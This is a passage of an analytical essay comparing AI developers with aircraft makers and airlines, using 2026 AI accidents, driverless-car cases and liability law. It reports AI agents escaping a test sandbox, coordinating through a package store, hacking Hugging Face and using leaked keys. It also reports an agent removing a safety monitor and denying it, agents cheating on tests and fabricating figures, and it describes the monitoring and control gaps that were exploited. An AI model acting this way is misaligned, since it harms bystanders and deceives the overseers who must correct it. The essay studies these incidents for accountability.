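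The developer builds the model and also trains it to act as the crew, as a flight school trains pilots. Some of the rules in the new Spec resemble the European training for junior ship's officers that Perrow described. According to Mowshowitz, the model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, report signs that oversight has failed, and voice its disagreements. It should warn a user who is about to make a bad decision and then respect the user's choice.

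But an airline can hire pilots from many schools, test them and dismiss the bad ones. A business that uses an agent gets the crew and the machine as a single product, so it can't replace one without the other. Pilots also differ from one another; Bryce McCormick, for example, had practised for an emergency that other captains had not considered. All the copies of a model have had the same training, so if one checks another's work, both may miss the same error. Dietterich recommended combining diverse models for this reason.

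A human crew also provides independent evidence. Pilots can report to NASA in confidence, their union can investigate, and they have their own lives to protect. An AI agent's account of an accident is shaped by the same training that may have caused the accident. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin notes.

It is also unclear who the captain is. A pilot in command has final authority over the flight, but the user of an agent ranks below both OpenAI and the business in the chain of command. Yet OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for what a Dot does. In some ways the user is more like British Petroleum than a captain. BP did not steer the Torrey Canyon, but its timetable influenced how the captain did.

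### Manufacturer, airline or both?

A developer can reasonably call itself a manufacturer when it cannot know what its customers will do with a model. OpenAI says that in API applications the model cannot detect whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. The customer chooses the purpose, connects the data, grants the permissions and decides how much checking the work needs. Dietterich's police examples show how much can depend on those choices. Boeing also sends out improvements, and that does not make it an operator. This argument is strongest for open-weight models. For hosted models it relies heavily on contracts that the developers wrote, and a contract can make a customer responsible for something the customer cannot change.

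AI developers can be compared to airlines because they mostly sell a service. A Dots user chooses the task, and OpenAI supplies the agent, runs it and sets its rules. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which is closer to charging fares than to selling aircraft. A near equivalent in aviation is the wet lease, in which one airline rents an aircraft and its crew from another. The company that supplies the crew normally keeps operational control, even though the other sells the tickets and chooses the routes. By that standard, a developer that hosts an agent for a bank is still operating it. But users have more control than airline passengers because they can give an agent access to things like their bank passwords, and a user who grants too much access has made an operator's decision. Unlike an airline, a developer also designed the system it operates, so it has no outside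 manufacturer to complain to about a fault.

Calling the developer both manufacturer and operator avoids that omission, and it is the most accurate description for two of the four arrangements. A developer that uses its own model internally does every job in the table. In a consumer product it does most of them, and the user mainly provides access, tasks and some supervision. "Both" is wrong for open weights, where the developer is the manufacturer and whoever runs the copy is the operator.

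It is hard to say who operates a model when a business uses it through an API, because the developer is both manufacturer and operator, but the business is an operator too. A bank that deploys an agent does part of an airline's job when it sets permissions, tests the product and supervises it. The developer does other parts by running and updating the model, and it also trained the model, which acts as the crew. If the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank may have given it too much access, the developer may have trained it badly, or an update may have changed how it interprets the bank's instructions. Neither company could easily identify the cause from its own records.

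## What do the 2026 accidents at AI developers show?

Several of the best-documented AI accidents of 2026 happened while developers were running their own models, so there was no customer to share the blame. When a bank's AI agent goes wrong, by contrast, the bank and the developer can blame each other. The developers' own accidents are the closest thing in AI to the record of captains and shipowners that Perrow used to judge shipping.

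The most fully reported case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A developer needs to know this before releasing a model to decide which safeguards it requires. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

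Two models took part in the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played the smaller role. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used and that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents. In this test, the agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. But they could all reach a store of software packages, and they began leaving one another messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents using this improvised message board between 7 and 13 July.

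OpenAI later tested what its other safeguards would have done:

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI normally used it | During the July test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous hacking | Customers' products | Off | They would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe |
| Product software and standing instructions | Customers' products | Off | They can make break-ins more than 100 times less likely |
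| A second model that reviews risky actions | Its coding product, Codex | Off | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Most staff use of coding agents and many training runs | Off | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI ran the tests when it already knew what to look for and had improved its monitoring. Even so, the filters were the only safeguard that clearly had to be off, since a filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure hacking ability. Monitoring could have run without affecting the scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of frontier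 models and the training of those models. The company apparently did not include a hacking test with the filters off in that category.

### Two months of warnings

The first sign came on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software store. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

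On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy activity continued for another week, until the store failed under the load on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported a flaw in the software to its supplier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

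According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Other employees had seen it in May and June. Babcock and Wilcox had the same problem before the Three Mile Island accident, when the engineers who understood the danger could not get clear instructions sent to the crews.

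Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool detected agents attacking the company's own network. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and made a public statement the day after.

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They had also broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on a service that OpenAI has not named. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's customers lost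 no data. The outside victims were bystanders in Perrow's sense, since they had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought OpenAI was lucky that the agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

### The agents as crew

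Experts disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the agents. Stokel-Walker quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who denied that the system had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Hobbhahn replied, in effect, that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to carry out the task.

If the agents were the crew, much of what they did looks like a forced error. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's builders had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward.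 OpenAI now wants to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping.

One agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, so the conditions did not determine what every agent would do. But with about 1,200 agents working and sharing what they found, OpenAI needed nearly all of them to refuse.

### Other cases

In September OpenAI published six more cases, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that needed company earnings figures, searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, and made up the figures when it still could not get them. Other models put files on public websites without asking the user. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes another case that OpenAI published, in which a model in training got past the access controls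 of a government statistics site and took data.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

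These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI searched millions of its past runs for misbehaviour, and a developer that searches less thoroughly will find fewer cases and seem safer. The voluntary reports that pilots send to NASA have the same problem. The total number of runs is also missing, and the same number of accidents would mean a much higher accident rate in a few thousand runs than in a hundred million.

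### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. It means that people, even if they aren't reckless, gradually come to accept a practice that breaks their own safety rules because they have done it many times without disaster. NASA's engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each shuttle that came home made the erosion look more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

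In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) list four causes: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, internal divisions that keep information from the people who need it, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. They find all four at frontier developers and cite the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that the danger is real.

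The decision of 27 June fits the idea well. Staff saw agents doing something they were not supposed to do and let the run continue. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier model, and employees who see it constantly may stop treating it as a warning. The decision to resume testing on 7 July fits less well. If the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, they cannot have come to regard it as normal. Poor communication within the company explains that decision better. The episode also lasted only about two months, whereas NASA's engineers had watched the seals for years.

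A more general weakness of the argument is that it doesn't show how often the drift ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show only how the drift works. Many organisations presumably tolerate small deviations for years without an accident, and no commission investigates them.

### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

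Perrow observed that owners like to call an accident unique. OpenAI's technical report comes close when it calls the intrusion an "outlier scenario" arising from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the company then published other cases that made the intrusion look less unusual. Under rules it announced in September, any employee can propose a case for publication, and OpenAI will publish simple ones within six business days. Complex cases involving third parties take longer, and these are generally the accidents most likely to have harmed bystanders.

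OpenAI also let outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. METR's full report (2026) states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators found that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

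But the investigators studied how the agents behaved, and OpenAI set the period they examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's online version of the report has it starting on 26 June. Both periods leave out the warnings in May and the days before OpenAI noticed the break-in. Most of what is known about the staff's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI. One reader of the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. OpenAI went somewhat further in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from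 inside the company.

The changes to how OpenAI runs its models have taken time and money, and a company that cared only about appearances could have chosen less expensive ones. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

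A second escape tested the new arrangements. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause work after the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The response was still much better than in June, when staff traced an alarm to the agents and let them carry on.

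OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system that resulted. A model moves from research to staff use and then to release, with a safety review before each step. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Frontier training takes place offline, and OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that staff can find the gaps first. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

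The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. In June and September the main problem was that people took hours to decide or decided wrongly, not the machinery for stopping a job. A less publicised change deals with this more directly. According to 日本時事新聞, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That will help with escapes like the last two, but less with kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor hasn't been set up to detect.

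### A test flight or an airline service?

Aircraft makers fly prototypes to their limits to learn where they fail, and the ExploitGym run was similar in some ways. OpenAI was testing what its models could do, one of the models was a prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately removed protections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes models in development from those in service, noting that the former may not have finished their safety training. If the run was a test flight, the accident belongs on the maker's record but reveals little about the risk to a bank whose agent runs with every safeguard on. OpenAI's results with its product safeguards support that reading. But failures in tests can also warn of trouble in service, as when the DC-10's cargo door blew off in certification tests four years before the crash near Paris.

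OpenAI looks no more careful if the run is judged as a test. American rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic, so that a failure will hurt few people besides the crew. OpenAI believed its closed environment served the same purpose, but had connected it to a service with internet access. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such testing was "totally normal" but that OpenAI probably should have cut the test off from the outside world entirely. He added that he did not know the details of its setup. If tests should be isolated in this way, the offline training environment is the most important of OpenAI's changes.

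In other ways the run was more like an airline's daily service. OpenAI called it "routine testing". Large numbers of agents worked for weeks, and on-call staff decided whether to let them continue, much as a dispatcher decides whether to release a flight. The resemblance is closer when OpenAI's employees use an unreleased model for their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then suspended access to it. If this counts as service, people should judge OpenAI as they would an airline, by how often things go wrong, how well staff report problems, and whether the person on call feels able to stop a run.

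Training and hacking tests fit the first description better, and staff use fits the second. OpenAI was the operator in both, because a maker that flies its own prototype is operating it, and OpenAI did every job from hosting the agents to investigating them. The difference affects what should happen beforehand. An American aircraft maker needs an FAA certificate before it can fly a prototype. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a comparable requirement, that a developer write a structured argument about the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under its November system, an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board check its decisions.

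## Is it safer when one company both builds and operates?

OpenAI both built and operated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Some American aviation groups combined the two roles until 1934, and some driverless taxi companies do so now. Their experience suggests that a company that operates its own product has good reasons to fix it quickly, but can also more easily keep an embarrassing failure to itself.

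### American aviation before 1934

In 1929 William Boeing and Frederick Rentschler, president of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, founded United Aircraft and Transport. The company quickly acquired several makers of propellers and aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. It also owned the airlines that became United Air Lines, so one group could build an aircraft, including its engine and propeller, and then fly passengers on it.

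At the time, airlines depended on government contracts to carry mail. The FAA's *Airmail Comes of Age* describes how a 1930 law let the postmaster general, Walter Folger Brown, change mail routes as he saw fit. He invited a few airlines to a meeting, later known as the Spoils Conference, and left out many smaller ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*, 24 of the 27 contracts went to airlines controlled by three holding companies. Eastern Air Transport won the route from New York to Washington even though its bid was three times that of a smaller airline.

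After a Senate investigation, President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts in February 1934 and had the Army fly the mail. Thirteen airmen died, five of them on flights carrying mail, according to EUROAVIA, a European association of aerospace students. Roosevelt soon returned the work to private airlines. The Air Mail Act of 12 June restored competitive bidding and dissolved the holding companies that owned both airlines and aircraft makers. That September, United split into an airline and two manufacturers, one of them Boeing.

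Congress required this separation in response to suspected collusion over public money, and safety was hardly a motive. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes Senator Hugo Black, who introduced the bill, as looking for ways to punish the airlines. The Army's crashes embarrassed the government, but they had nothing to do with who owned the factories. Flying became safer later in the 1930s, but better aircraft, radio navigation and closer federal regulation arrived in the same years, so we cannot tell from the accident record what the separation contributed.

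An episode from just before the law better shows what an outside customer can do. United's airlines had first claim on Boeing's new 247 airliner, so their rival TWA would have had to wait for about 60 deliveries. In 1932 TWA instead asked other manufacturers for an aircraft that could take off with a full load from any of its airports after losing an engine. Douglas built one and later developed it into the DC-3. The 247 could also stay in the air on one engine, so Boeing's design was not necessarily less safe. But TWA could set its own safety requirement and buy from another manufacturer, which United's airlines had little reason to do.

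### Waymo runs what it builds

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, develops a driving system and operates a fleet of taxis that use it. It buys the cars from other manufacturers. The passenger chooses a destination and has no part in the driving.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

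| Outcome | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer | 56 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The improvement is smaller for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169. The count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

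Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download the data. The differences are too large to be explained by chance. The calculations could even understate the gap in serious injuries, because Waymo reports very minor collisions while many human drivers don't, and the company corrects for this only in the figures for all injuries.

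The result covers ordinary streets but not motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and Waymo cannot adjust it for the time of day. The result also combines many versions of the software, so it does not directly measure how safe the latest version is.

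Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. The district knew because its buses carry cameras. Waymo then issued a recall, which for a company that runs its own fleet means changing the software in every car. Waymo could easily distribute a fix once it had one that worked, but an outsider with its own evidence had to point out that its first fix had failed.

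### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had the same arrangement as Waymo. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Over the next day Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials. They played a video of the accident, hoping officials would see the dragging in it, but did not mention the dragging themselves. Poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator, and in public it emphasised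 the human driver who had hit the woman first.

California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, though Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete reporting and $500,000 more after admitting to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

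The accident supports both sides of the argument about integration. Cruise had no customer to blame, it recalled all 950 of its cars within about five weeks to change the software, and its owner eventually lost the business. Few aircraft makers have lost so much over a design fault that killed nobody. But the prospect of these losses also gave Cruise a reason to say as little as possible, and most of them came only after officials discovered what it had left out. There was no separate fleet company with its own copy of the records and an interest in showing that the software was at fault.

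A separate operator might not have changed the outcome, because separation makes a fault harder to hide but doesn't ensure that anyone orders the repair. McDonnell Douglas could not hide the DC-10's door failure over Windsor from American Airlines, which operated the plane, yet the FAA still settled for voluntary bulletins.

### Tesla and the driver who remained responsible

Tesla has mostly sold driver assistance to car owners, who remain responsible for driving, although it began its own taxi service in 2025. Its Autopilot system can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

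On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

Tesla argued at the trial that it had never intended Autopilot to replace a driver's attention, but it had made bold claims in describing the system, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). In August 2025 the jury attributed 67% of the responsibility for the crash to McGee's negligence and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that was about $42.6 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M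 Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside.

Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a jury can find that a driver contributed more to a crash and still think the maker's conduct deserved punishment. The appeal may settle the separate question of whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough.

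Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, sees the punitive award as finally making a company pay for overselling its product. If the appeal removes that award, Tesla will owe about a sixth of the total. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, whereas a fleet operator would have had to deal with the wrecked car, the injured people and the regulator the next morning.

Tesla's arrangement separates the maker from the person who operates the car, but the owner is a very weak substitute for an airline. McGee could not inspect the software or compare its faults across thousands of cars. He also had no employer to train him or to notice that he had stopped watching the road. His lapse of attention looks partly like one of Perrow's forced errors.

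### Why the crash rates cannot settle the question

The difference between Waymo's and Tesla's safety records can't simply be credited to who operates the car, because the two companies' products are used under different conditions. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in a few mapped areas, whereas owners use Tesla's driver assistance in many more places, often on motorways, where crashes per mile are usually less frequent. A Tesla driver can also take over before a mistake becomes a crash, so Tesla's record reflects both the software and the driver. The companies also use different sensors, and Waymo maintains its whole fleet itself.

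Cruise is perhaps a better guide. Like Waymo, it both built and operated its driving system, and it worked in one of the same cities. Cruise lost its permits because it was not honest, while Waymo's published record kept improving. Two companies are too few for a general rule, but integration clearly did not determine how either behaved.

British officials also caution against generalising from Waymo's figures. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on safety principles, warns that one operator's results may not apply to the rest of the industry or to Britain. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is also unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's more complex roads. The committee heard doubts about the companies' safety claims from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency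 when driverless taxis arrived there.

### Britain names the roles

*Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's 2022 overview of their proposals, starts from the idea that the human driver can no longer be the main focus of accountability once a car drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely follows their plan and divides the driver's old responsibilities among three parties.

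| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the vehicle's manufacturer or the software developer | Ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally |
| Licensed operator where no user is in charge | An organisation that oversees journeys, typically from a remote centre | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey |
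| User in charge | A person in a position to take control while the car drives itself | Taking over when the car asks; other duties such as insurance and seat belts |

Under the Act, a user in charge cannot normally be prosecuted for how the car drives. That protection ends if the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also does not apply if the person has tampered with the car to make it drive itself somewhere it shouldn't. McGee would not have qualified, because he would still have been the driver: Autopilot required him to keep watching the road. The Act deals with his kind of case mainly by restricting marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself.

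The roles are separate, but one company can hold both. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport expects that some organisations will be both self-driving entity and operator, as Waymo would be, and promises a scheme that suits them. A company that does both has two sets of duties and can't use one role as an excuse for failing in the other.

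The Act also has provisions meant to make up for the lack of an independent customer. A company in either role commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information when required. Managers who agree to the offence can be guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise's silence about the dragging could well have been an offence under the Act, but the longer sentence would have applied only if the same thing had later happened to someone else. Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of accidents without assigning blame, as other inspectors in Britain already do for aircraft, trains and ships.

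None of this has been tried on a driverless service. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A permit for driverless passenger services became available in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Uber launched the service in September with Wayve, a British company that develops the driving system, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

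That partnership is closer to the relationship between an airline and an aircraft maker than anything at Waymo or Tesla. Uber is large enough to compare suppliers, and it would have a commercial reason to complain about a system that kept stopping in traffic. But the partnership began only three months ago and its cars have drivers in the seats, so it can't yet provide a fair comparison with Waymo.

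### A faster repair or an outside witness?

The best argument for integration is that it exposes designers to the consequences of their work, from which Perrow saw they were protected. If a Waymo car blocks a junction, Waymo has to move it. Its engineers can get the car's records at once, without waiting for a customer to notice a pattern and persuade a field representative that it matters. They can then fix the problem in every car. Babcock and Wilcox might have acted sooner on its engineers' warnings if it had owned the reactor at Three Mile Island and stood to lose it.

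However, those warnings might not have passed from one department to another even if the manufacturer had owned the plant. Cruise's engineers and managers worked for the same company and still gave regulators an incomplete account. A shorter feedback loop helps only if the people who receive the feedback are willing to act on it and to tell others when the public is at risk.

An independent customer, such as an airline, has money at stake when the product fails, and can refuse a delivery, buy from a competitor or give investigators its own records. To do any of this, it needs expertise and a real choice of suppliers. TWA had both in 1932, and Uber may have both now. A Tesla owner has a choice of cars but little expertise.

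In frontier AI, the businesses that build on an API come closest to this kind of customer. A developer using a model internally has no such customer, and in July the first outside witness was a victim, Hugging Face. Splitting developers from the companies that host their models, much as Congress split United, would create another witness, but it would also delay the response to a dangerous fault, because the company running the model could not retrain it. The British approach avoids that delay by letting one company do both jobs and threatening its managers with prison if they mislead the regulator. It works only if the regulator knows what information to require, which is harder when only the company has seen the failure.

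## Whom do law and public blame treat as the operator of an AI system?

Britain's law on self-driving cars assigns each job in running a car to a specific party. Rules for AI in general are less clear about who is responsible for what. The European Union gives duties to both developers and deployers, while the United States has left most of the question to its courts. Neither system settles who is responsible for an agent that one company trained, another deployed and someone else instructed.

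### Europe divides the duties

The AI Act gives different duties to a system's provider, usually its developer, and to its deployer. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants, the provider supplies instructions for use. The deployer must follow them and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*). This is close to the division between an aircraft maker, which writes the manual, and an airline, which trains the crew.

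Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants could therefore take on the provider's duties, although it can't retrain the model. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

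Developers of the most capable models have further duties that do not depend on how anyone uses those models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

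A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm from products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The harm must be an injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for work. A person who asks an agent to tidy up files and loses family photographs could claim as a victim, despite having given the instruction. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's system could not claim, because missing out on a job is not one of these harms.

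Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer, but a deployer that only uses a system carelessly does not. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the EU has withdrawn it (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*). Those claims now depend on each country's ordinary law.

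### Washington prefers lawsuits

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law will keep AI safer than new rules would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, places responsibility on whoever gave the AI system its instructions. According to Hennis, Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that agents are tools, and that he would resist describing them as actors that "break loose". He said companies had sometimes described systems acting beyond human control, but later reviews of the audit trails showed that the systems had done what someone told them to do. Reuters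 took him to mean the developers who instruct agents.

When a developer runs its own agents, Bessent and Ferguson would blame the same company. OpenAI both built and instructed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but nobody told them to attack it, so Ferguson's account of the audit trails fits that case only loosely. When a bank's customer instructs an agent, Bessent's principle puts the blame on the developer, while Ferguson's puts it on the customer or the bank.

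The FTC had already moved towards sparing toolmakers in December 2025, when it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC explained that its original complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote anything deceptive or had reason to know its users would break the law. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* quotes the FTC as saying that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". That reasoning works well when a customer deliberately misuses a writing tool, but much less well when an agent does something its user never asked for.

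States and members of Congress differ on whom to treat as the operator of an AI system. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes California's law, Stanciuc describes the federal proposals, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Colorado's law.

| Measure | Status | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI; none of them may argue that the AI itself caused the harm |
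| Colorado's replacement for its AI Act | Passed in 2026 | Developers and deployers, in proportion to their fault, when an automated decision leads to a discrimination claim |
| Hawley and Murphy's Senate bill | Proposed | Developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills |
| Trahan's House bill | Draft | Developers, even if they took reasonable care |

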